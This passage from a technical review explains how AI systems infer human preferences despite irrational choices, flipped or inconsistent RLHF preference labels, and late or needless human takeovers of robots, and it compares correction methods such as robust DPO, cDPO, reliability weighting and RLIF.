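Later theoretical work has asked which departures from a model are tolerable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far a person may depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. They argue that misspecification will never disappear entirely, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The fault need not lie in the model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate point to earlier findings that a mistake about which options the person was choosing between can be catastrophic.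 If someone takes the stairs because the lift is broken, a system that doesn't know about the lift will infer a fondness for stairs. (A person may also care about something that the system has no way to represent, which matters when people physically correct robots.)

Most of these models also assume that the way people choose doesn't change over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still learning, such as a viewer trying out genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the viewer's average loss, compared with always watching the best genre, shrinks towards zero. The system can then learn which genre the viewer likes best, but no method can guarantee learning how strongly the viewer prefers it. Someone who slightly prefers thrillers to comedies and someone who can't stand comedies may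 both end up watching only thrillers.

If the viewer's choices instead settle into a Boltzmann pattern, the viewer will keep watching the occasional comedy, and how often depends on how much they like comedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a system can then learn how strong the preferences are just by counting choices. But their method takes β as known, so a system that assumed the wrong β would still get the scale wrong.

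### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

A system can't determine both a person's goals and their errors from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The system observes only the resulting behaviour, so recovering both parts is like recovering two numbers from their product.

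For example, if someone always takes crisps instead of fruit, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Crisps | Takes what they want |
| Fruit | Always takes the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Takes crisps regardless |

The Boltzmann model has the same problem. If someone picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, a β of 1 with a gap of 1 in favour of A and a β of −1 with a gap of 1 in favour of B fit equally well. Researchers normally allow only positive values of β, which is a sensible assumption about people but doesn't come from the data.

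Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes the system already knows what they would do in every possible situation. More observation does help with other ambiguities in reward inference. For instance, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that data from sufficiently varied environments can make a learned reward work in new ones, even if the data don't completely determine the reward. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that varied environments resolve the ambiguity when the person is known to choose optimally, which is in doubt here.

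The paper's example is less artificial than a person who always gets it backwards. Alice has a very strong poker hand and must call or fold against Bob, who can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards but is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the stronger one. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call. Most people could tell which goal she had by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but only because they already assume a great deal about how people behave.

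Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to distinguish a person's goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to that program. "She wants to do whatever she does" takes barely more code than a description of her behaviour. A realistic account is probably much longer, because it must specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, for example that irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, but the problem with reversed goals doesn't depend on it.

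### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that reward inference is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the crisp-eater who always does the opposite of what they want. People agree less easily on finer judgments. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about which choice in a gambling problem was rational.

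Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave much of this judgment to a language model. It estimates the probability, D, that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the system sets β for that choice to

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With t at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. In tests on questions designed to provoke biases, the researchers made three-quarters of the training choices favour the biased answer. Models trained with the adjusted β favoured biased answers less than models trained without it. However, a low β only discounts a biased choice and can't turn it into evidence for the opposite. The method also needs someone to define what counts as a bias. That is easier for an error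 in probability than for a taste in snacks.

Another reply is to watch people pursue known goals, as Ghosal and colleagues did to fit β. If someone told to collect coins picks the better route 73 per cent of the time, their β can't be −1. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to train a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a separate model of how people choose. Sometimes the goal is known without being assigned. The paper describes an earlier study that estimated drivers' skill by taking it as given that hitting obstacles is undesirable.

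Known goals help separate what people want from the mistakes they make only if people make the same kinds of mistake when they pursue their own goals. The optimists in the simulations made different kinds of mistake in different tasks, even though the tasks differed only in which colours carried a reward. Someone who plans carefully to win points in a game may plan badly for their health, and people may not fully adopt a goal that a researcher assigns them.

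Combining several kinds of feedback can also help. Suppose a person picks crisps over fruit 98 per cent of the time when asked to compare them, and 73 per cent of the time at lunch. The log-odds are about 4 and 1. If the underlying preference is the same in both settings, β is about four times as high for the comparisons, and the system can infer this without any right answers. It still can't determine either value of β, or even its sign, because answers to questions count as behaviour too in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework.

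Inferring a person's goals is even harder when the two kinds of feedback conflict. A person who says they prefer fruit but eats crisps may lack willpower, or may be giving the answer they think the researcher wants. Watching more lunches and asking the same question again would not show which explanation is right without some further assumption.

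## Errors in the preference labels that train language models

Developers of language models face the same problem even when they ask people directly which of two answers they prefer. Some of the choices are slips. Others come from people who had no preference, or who had a preference that another annotator didn't share. The usual training method treats all these choices alike, and most proposed corrections assume that they are all slips.

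### How comparisons train a model

The standard observation model for comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the Boltzmann model with two options and β fixed at 1. If r(A) is the reward of answer A, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The gap in reward is therefore the log-odds of the preference. If people prefer A 90 per cent of the time, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.20.

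In RLHF, developers first use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score. If Δ is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, training minimises

L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ)

which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

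*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It uses the same loss, but calculates Δ from the language model's own probabilities:

Δ = τ × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it, and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, and τ is 0.5, then Δ is about 0.69, which corresponds to a 67 per cent chance that a person prefers the chosen answer.

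Direct preference optimization (DPO) made preference training much more accessible. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert recalls that improving on DPO was as exciting in 2024 as reinforcement learning was in 2025 and tool use in 2026. Most of the research on faulty preference labels uses DPO, but the same corrections apply to reward models because both use the same loss.

### What flipped labels do to the reward

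The simplest model of annotator error has one number, the *flip rate* η, which is the probability that a recorded preference is the reverse of the one intended. A record in favour of A is then either a true preference for A that survived or a true preference for B that flipped:

recorded preference for A = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

If p is 0.9 and η is 0.2, the label favors A with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. A reward model trained without correcting for label errors will still rank A above B, but it will learn a gap of ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05, instead of 2.20.

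| Flip rate | Recorded preference for A | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.52 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 34% | −0.66 |

A wrong value of β multiplies every gap by the same number, but flips shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. At a flip rate of 0.2, the recorded preference cannot exceed 80 per cent, so no inferred gap can exceed 1.39. A minor merit that wins 60 per cent of comparisons keeps 59 per cent of its gap, while a serious flaw that loses 99 per cent of them keeps only 29 per cent. If the reward model adds such gaps together, the flaw should outweigh eleven minor merits, but after the flips six minor merits outweigh it.

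When the flip rate is above one half, the labels rank the worse answer above the better one. This is most likely to happen on one kind of prompt, such as medical questions where a confident wrong answer reads better than a hedged correct one. If the flip rate there is 0.7, the better answer wins only 34 per cent of the recorded comparisons, and collecting more of them increases the system's confidence in the wrong ranking. The average flip rate can hide this. It is only 0.16 if such prompts make up a tenth of the data and the flip rate is 0.1 everywhere else.

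*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20 to 40 per cent of preference labels to be noisy, but it counts both ambiguous and incorrect preferences as noise. If people prefer response A to response B only 70 per cent of the time, 30 per cent of the labels will favour B without any mistake, and the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for that. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) therefore models uncertainty and mislabelling separately. Its "uncertain" annotators behave as if every reward gap were smaller, so they rarely err on easy pairs, while its "mislabelling" annotators flip easy pairs as often as hard ones.

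### Correcting for a known flip rate

One common remedy is *label smoothing*, which Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO (cDPO). It gives some weight to the possibility that the label is wrong:

cDPO loss = (1 − η) × L(Δ) + η × L(−Δ)

This stops the model from becoming nearly certain about a pair it has seen only once. But it shrinks the recorded preference a second time, from 74 per cent to 64, by the same formula as the flips, instead of undoing them.

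Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

robust DPO loss = [(1 − η) × L(Δ) − η × L(−Δ)] / (1 − 2η)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the clean labels. In the example, it turns the recorded 0.74 into (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6, which is 0.9 again. With unlimited data, the losses lead to these results:

| Labels and loss | Learned preference for A | Reward gap |
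|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 90% | 2.20 |
| 20% flipped, ordinary loss | 74% | 1.05 |
| 20% flipped, cDPO | 64% | 0.59 |
| 20% flipped, robust DPO | 90% | 2.20 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues find that, under the assumptions of their proof, robust DPO needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, where η is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

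The correction also works only on average. For a single pair at a flip rate of 0.2, the loss is 1.33 × L(Δ) − 0.33 × L(−Δ), which keeps falling as Δ grows. A model that can memorise individual pairs can therefore lower its loss without limit by becoming more certain of each recorded label, including the flipped ones.

In the researchers' main test, a small language model, gpt2-large, learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40 per cent of them. The classifier gave the model's reviews an average score of 0.88 with ordinary DPO. Smoothing the labels (cDPO) lowered the score to 0.83, while robust DPO raised it to 0.99, which matched training on clean labels. When the researchers trained a separate reward model instead, smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the correction raised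 it to 0.94.

The developer has to choose η, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. With η set to 0.1 on Anthropic's collection of dialogues, robust DPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7b over its starting version by 51 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for ordinary DPO and 39 per cent for cDPO.

### A loss that limits the pull of any one label

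Another way to use the flip rate is to write down the probability of the recorded label and train the model to maximise it:

loss = −log[(1 − η) × σ(Δ) + η × σ(−Δ)]

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rejected this loss because its average differs from the clean loss. It still reaches its minimum at the correct learned preference, which is 0.9 in the example. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss in a different way, up to a constant that doesn't affect training.

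This loss limits how much a single label can influence training. When a label strongly contradicts what the model has learned, with Δ at −5, ordinary DPO pushes the model towards the label with a weight of 0.99, while this loss, at a flip rate of 0.2, uses a weight of about 0.02. The lower weight is useful if the label is a slip. But if most labels on a certain kind of prompt are wrong, the few correct ones will also look like slips and have almost no effect on training.

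Wang and colleagues prove that a developer who doesn't know the exact flip rate can safely overestimate it, but their proof assumes that everyone's true preference is certain. If people instead prefer A 90 per cent of the time and the true flip rate is 0.1, 82 per cent of the recorded labels will favour A. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 0.2 will correct this to (0.82 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 103 per cent, so training will widen the gap between A and B without limit, as if the preference for A were unanimous.

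The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 chose the trained model's answer over the starting model's.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 |
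| Wang and colleagues' loss | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |

The new loss did not perform best in every test. On summaries of Reddit posts with 40 per cent of labels flipped, it won 77.2 per cent of comparisons, while another method, Dr.DPO, won 82.9 per cent.

IPO is the most informative row because it doesn't model flips. It pulls Δ towards a fixed value instead of always rewarding a wider gap. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, IPO achieved about two-thirds of the new loss's gain over DPO. Much of the benefit of "denoising" may therefore come from preventing overconfidence. *DPO-PRO* explicitly takes this approach, using what amounts to ordinary DPO with a penalty for overconfidence when the preference signal is weak.

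### How much random error ordinary training tolerates

Since flips below one half leave the order intact, a large enough dataset should allow even the ordinary loss to pick the better answer. Im and Li work out when this happens for DPO, IPO and related methods. In their setting, a prompt is a point in the language model's internal space. The points form two clusters, one for prompts where the first answer is right and one for prompts where the second is, and training stops after a limited number of steps. With high probability, the share of new pairs that the model gets wrong is at most

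c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where d is the number of dimensions, γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, and c is a constant. The guarantee holds if the clusters are far enough apart and the flip rate is below one half by a margin of order ((2 + γ) / γ) × √(log N / N), where N is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 dimensions, as in some Llama models, the exponential is about 0.02 when γ is 0.1 and practically zero when γ is 0.5.

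Loosely packed clusters need far more data. The number of comparisons, N, must grow at least in proportion to 1 / (γ²(1 − 2η)²), where η is the share of flipped labels, so going from 20 to 40 per cent flips takes nine times as many comparisons. The bound covers only which answer the model ranks higher, so it can hold even if the reward gap between the answers has halved.

Im and Li checked this by fine-tuning Llama models on statements about particular attitudes, with between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels flipped. Accuracy fell less on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the two kinds of statement were farther apart in the model's internal space, than on "desire to remove safety precautions". The separation also varied between models. It was widest in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was the most robust to flipped labels, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B was the least robust.

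They expect the theorem to hold when each pair has its own flip rate, with the average rate replacing η. That is plausible if the flips are scattered, but not if they fall on pairs that share a feature the model can recognise.

### Flip rates that depend on the content

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated that case in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They scored each pair with a randomly chosen formula based on features such as the length of the answers, then flipped the label on every pair whose score passed a threshold. The labels were therefore always wrong for some kinds of pair and always right for the rest. They trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on a version of Anthropic's dialogues called HH_Golden and tested it on clean labels. The last column of the table shows the calculated score for ordinary DPO if it learned the reverse order for the flipped kinds and was otherwise unaffected.

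| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Xu and colleagues' method | DPO if it learned the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 99.2% | 89.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 79.3% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 99.0% | 69.6% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% | 59.8% |

Ordinary DPO loses about one point of accuracy for each percentage point of flipped labels, as it would if it learned the wrong order wherever the labels were wrong. Scattered flips at the same rates should have done much less damage, because these pairs are very easy to tell apart. Robust DPO is barely more accurate than ordinary DPO when 30 per cent of labels are flipped and slightly less accurate at 40 per cent, probably because it assumes a single flip rate that is wrong for every pair.

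Xu and colleagues use the bounded loss from the previous method but give each pair its own flip rate, η. They estimate η by logistic regression from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the size of the reward gap. If the estimate exceeds one half, training pushes the model towards the answer the annotator rejected. The developer doesn't need to know any flip rate in advance but must assume that annotators' mistakes depend on those features.

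The labels alone cannot justify such a reversal. A flip rate of 0.3 with a true preference of 0.9 produces the same records as a flip rate of 0.7 with a true preference of 0.1. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem, in which a person's goals and errors can both be reversed without changing the behaviour. Xu and colleagues get around it by training the language model for a while before relying on the estimated flip rates. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so labels that conflict with the early pattern are more likely to be wrong. In one comparison with 20 per cent of labels flipped, removing this warm-up reduced accuracy from 98.4 to 77.0 per cent. If the mistakes formed the general pattern, the method would probably reverse the correct labels.

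The gains carried over to larger models. On UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 65.0 per cent with ordinary DPO to 78.9 per cent, and Mistral-7B's rose from 62.1 to 78.5 per cent.

### Estimating who is reliable

When several people judge each pair, a system can look for errors by estimating each annotator's reliability instead of examining the text. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) models each annotator with a confusion matrix for three answers (A is better, B is better, or a tie). It uses expectation-maximisation to estimate these matrices and the likely true preferences together. An annotator's reliability, qⱼ, is their average accuracy over the three true answers.

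They drop the pairs that the method judges to be ties and weight the rest by how far the annotators agree:

loss = w × L(Δ), where w = ½ × [tanh(s / λ) + 1]

The agreement score s is 1 when all annotators who took a side chose the same one and 0 when the reliability-weighted vote is evenly split. The constant λ controls how sharply the weight depends on s. With λ at 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51, whereas ordinary DPO would weight them equally.

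This method works without a flip rate, but it requires repeated judgments and a record of who made them, which few public datasets provide. Huang and colleagues used MultiPref, with 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators, and HelpSteer2, with 11,824 pairs. Because HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, the researchers treated everyone who gave the first judgment on a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on.

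On MultiPref, the method raised the score of a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. The score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell slightly, from 78.2 to 77.1. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that became unstable on this data. On HelpSteer2, ordinary DPO lowered Llama's score from 36.9 per cent before any preference training to 35.0. With the new method the score was 36.7, still slightly below where it started.

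A much simpler method is to leave out the labels that annotators said they were least confident about. Doing this with MultiPref raised Llama's Arena-Hard score to 45.2 per cent, achieving about half of the full method's gain. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2 with an adjustment for answer length, it achieved only about a fifth of the full method's gain.

When nobody knows the right answer, annotators count as reliable if they agree with the others. Huang and colleagues say that the "true preference" in their method is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct answer. But an annotator who consistently holds an unusual view will still get a low reliability score, and the method will give their vote less weight.

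### Whether artificial flips resemble real mistakes

Most of the large gains come from experiments in which the researchers flipped labels themselves. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues and Wang and colleagues flipped them at random, as their theories assume. Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on features of the content, but they chose those features, and their method looked for errors linked to one of them, answer length. *RE-PO* attributes errors in real datasets to inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and adversarial or low-effort annotators, each of which would affect some people or topics more than others.

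The evidence that these methods help is weaker when no labels have been deliberately flipped. On the unaltered UltraFeedback data, Xu and colleagues' method raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 68.2 per cent to 73.1, but its win rate was almost the same as with ordinary DPO (66.9 per cent against 67.0). UltraFeedback's preferences also come from an AI, so that result concerns an AI's mistakes rather than a human annotator's. Wang and colleagues report clearer gains without added flips, but IPO also improved on ordinary DPO in several of those tests. With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO won 65.4 per cent of comparisons, IPO 72.7 and their new loss 74.3.

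The harm from flips also varies widely between experiments. *ROPO* cites a finding that 10 per cent more noise can lower DPO's win rate by 30 per cent. In Wang and colleagues' test on Anthropic's dialogues, random flips of 20 per cent lowered the win rate by only 5 points. In Xu and colleagues' test on HH_Golden, content-dependent flips of 10 per cent cut the win rate from 87 per cent to 34, although the model still ranked 93.5 per cent of test pairs correctly. A developer therefore can't predict the damage from the flip rate alone. Huang and colleagues' results on MultiPref are probably the best current guide to what correcting real human labels achieves, and those gains are modest.

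### Labels with no preference behind them

All these corrections assume that each annotator had a preference and that the recorded label may reverse it. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should check whether annotators had a preference before deciding how to combine labels. They distinguish four kinds of response. They would exclude or discount *non-attitudes*, which are answers from people who have no view but respond because the task requires it. For *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot, they would improve the questions. For *measurement artefacts*, which come from the task itself, for instance from a misread instruction, they would repair the task. They would train on the fourth kind, genuine preferences.

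In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference that hadn't settled. These proportions depend on the researchers' judgment and describe only the inconsistent ratings.

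In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded but equivalent request. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of 281 such comparisons between equivalent prompts. These comparisons all came from only three pairs of prompts, so the figure may not be typical.

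If people with no preference chose at random, they would do little harm, because their choices would split evenly and the Bradley–Terry model would correctly estimate a reward gap of zero. Their choices do more harm when they depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, because the model then assigns reward to it. Ghafouri and colleagues found a bias of this kind in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

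That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 will rarely give the same prompt two ratings 15 points apart, so filtering for consistency may partly select for severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use those traits to screen out inconsistent raters when recruiting.

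### Error or a difference in values

Removing inconsistent or outvoted labels can also remove evidence of people's values. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators firmly prefer blunt advice and 40 per cent firmly prefer gentle advice. Their labels would split 60 to 40, as they would if everyone preferred blunt advice but mislabelled 40 per cent of the time. A correction that assumes this error rate would be right in the second case, but in the first it would treat the only evidence of what the minority wants as mistakes and train the model to be blunt with everybody.

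Asking the same people again helps to separate random flips from firm views. If 40 per cent of answers were flipped at random, a person would repeat their first answer only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while people with firm views would nearly always repeat it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such retests on a small part of a dataset, along with questions that change the wording or the order of the answers. They consider the answers that pass these tests the most suitable to combine, or to keep as a record of differing views.

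Retests don't catch every misunderstanding, because an annotator can interpret a term the same wrong way each time. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this disagreement would look like a clash of values, though clearer instructions might remove it. To tell whether a disagreement is about values or wording, a developer has to ask annotators how they understood the question or compare how different groups answer related questions.

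Systematic mistakes, like real differences in preference, can persist when annotators are retested. An annotator who wrongly believes that a drug dose is safe will choose the dangerous answer every time. A pharmacist can identify that mistake, and correcting the label does not override anyone's preference. But when one annotator finds a joke cruel and others find it funny, no expert can settle who is right. A developer who trains a single reward model on the majority's choice is then deciding whose preferences the system will serve, and an estimated flip rate is not a reason to favor either side.

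## Learning from takeovers and physical corrections of robots

An annotator comparing two chatbot answers can take their time, but someone supervising a robot has to judge it while it moves and take control if it goes wrong. A learning robot can draw three conclusions from a takeover. The first is that the person thought the situation was bad or about to become bad. The second is that the person's next actions are what they think the robot should have done. The third is that the robot's behaviour until then was probably acceptable, because the person could have stepped in earlier and didn't. The third conclusion is the weakest, but it applies to the most data, since a robot usually spends most of its time uninterrupted.

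### Late, inattentive, needless and clumsy takeovers

Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second and starts to go wrong at decision 41. The supervisor needs 0.8 seconds to notice and react, so they take over at decision 49. If the robot treats every decision before the takeover as acceptable, it mislabels eight bad ones, 41 to 48. Twenty such takeovers produce 160 wrong labels, all from the first moments of a mistake. The error is systematic, so more takeovers won't average it out.

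A developer could discard the last second of data before each takeover. If the robot makes ten decisions per second, this discards seven good decisions when the supervisor reacts in 0.3 seconds, and leaves five bad ones when they take 1.5 seconds. Long delays occur in the data of *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), where many people corrected a robot only when its movement was nearly over. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models delay as a threshold that the robot's error must reach before the supervisor reacts. The threshold is low for a focused expert, while a distracted one reacts only to critical errors or not at all.

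When a supervisor is inattentive, the lack of a takeover is weaker evidence that the robot behaved well, and when they take over needlessly, a takeover is weaker evidence that it behaved badly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 short stretches of driving are bad. The supervisor watches 70 per cent of the time and catches 90 per cent of the bad stretches they watch, so they take over in 63 of the 100. They also take over needlessly in 45 of the 900 good stretches. Only 58 per cent of the 108 takeovers are justified, and 37 of the 892 uninterrupted stretches, about 4 per cent, are bad.

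Needless takeovers can also slow learning. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that letting a robot explore within safety limits often works better than guiding it frequently. Under its protocol, operators complete the task themselves for the first three to five attempts and later let the robot fail, even when it is heading in a completely wrong direction. A lack of intervention therefore doesn't mean that the operator approves of what the robot is doing.

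A person's correction may itself be clumsy. *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as a mix of good and bad examples, and cites a finding that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robot's hand jump.

### Copying what the person did

The simplest approach is to train the robot to copy the corrections. Robots that learn only from complete demonstrations have trouble recovering from their own mistakes, because a small error can take them into a situation that no demonstration covers. In an earlier algorithm, DAgger, an expert shows what to do in the situations the robot reaches, but may have no control over the robot, or may gain and lose control at random. When the robot is a car, the expert can experience this as a lag in the steering and start to overcorrect.

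Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, let the person take control whenever they judge the situation unsafe and keep it until they hand it back. The robot adds only the person's actions during takeovers to its original demonstrations. With a standard logarithmic loss, it then minimises

loss = −Σ log π(person's action | what the robot observed)

where π is the probability that the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, gives to the person's action. The sum runs over the demonstrations and the takeovers.

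A simulated test compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and with learning from demonstrations alone. A car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two, with fewer collisions and road departures per metre.

HG-DAgger draws no conclusion from uninterrupted behaviour, so it wouldn't label decisions 41 to 48 as good. But it assumes the person's correction is worth copying. It also depends on the person reacting in time, because a late takeover teaches the robot how to get out of trouble but not how to avoid it. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where experts can't quickly recognise and respond to danger.

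Delay could also affect a warning threshold that Kelly and colleagues derive from takeovers. They record how much several versions of the policy disagree each time the person steps in, and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. If people react late, the recorded disagreement will probably be too high, and so will the threshold.

### Penalising whatever led to the takeover

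A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash has recognised a mistake, but has not shown how to drive well. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, therefore use the takeover as a penalty. The decision just before it gets a reward of −1 and other decisions get 0. The robot then uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-run value, Q, of each action:

Q(situation, action) = reward + γ × Q(next situation, next action)

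Here γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The robot learns to prefer actions with a high Q, which are the least likely to lead to a takeover.

This method can tolerate some delay. In the example, the penalty falls on decision 48, but with γ at 0.99, decision 41 still receives a penalty of about 0.93. Good decisions shortly before 41 receive nearly as much. The robot needs many attempts to tell good decisions from bad ones, because only the bad ones will repeatedly lead to takeovers.

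Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated tasks with experts of varying ability. The scores below are scaled so that a reference expert scores 100. In the fourth column, the simulated supervisor usually stepped in when the robot's action was clearly worse than the expert's, and in the last column the supervisor stepped in at random.

| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers |
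|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking | about 110 | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| Walking | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 80 | 109 | 94 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

RLIF far outperformed a weak expert as long as the takeovers followed bad actions. It therefore replaces the assumption that people act well with the assumption that they know when to step in. Its theoretical guarantee also depends on this second assumption. The robot's shortfall from the best possible policy is limited by the person's skill or their judgment, whichever is better, plus a term that grows with the size of the mistakes the person tolerates.

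The simulated supervisors judged actions by a learned estimate of their value, and RLIF did worse when that estimate was less accurate. When a real person supervised a robot arm, RLIF learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and then succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 per cent success. One person's timing was good enough for these two tasks, but the results don't show how much poor timing RLIF can tolerate.

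### Modelling when people step in

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the robot a model of how likely a person is to take over. In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. A person is more likely to step in if they expect the robot to hit the jar, and if the jar is glass rather than plastic. They have to decide before seeing what the robot does next, so a needless takeover may only mean that they mispredicted the robot's next move.

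The model assumes that the probability of a takeover is

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(person's action) − average Q(action they expect from the robot) − c)

where Φ turns any number into a probability and c is the effort of stepping in. Suppose the person's action would be better by 2 units. They take over 84 per cent of the time if c is 1, and 16 per cent if c is 3.

The effort of taking over also determines how much the robot can learn from being left alone. A person would leave the robot alone 84 per cent of the time when its action is as good as theirs and taking over is easy (c = 1), and almost always when taking over is hard (c = 3). By Bayes' rule, being left alone cuts the odds that the action was 2 units worse, rather than equally good, to about a fifth of their previous value in the easy case, but only by about 16 per cent in the hard case.

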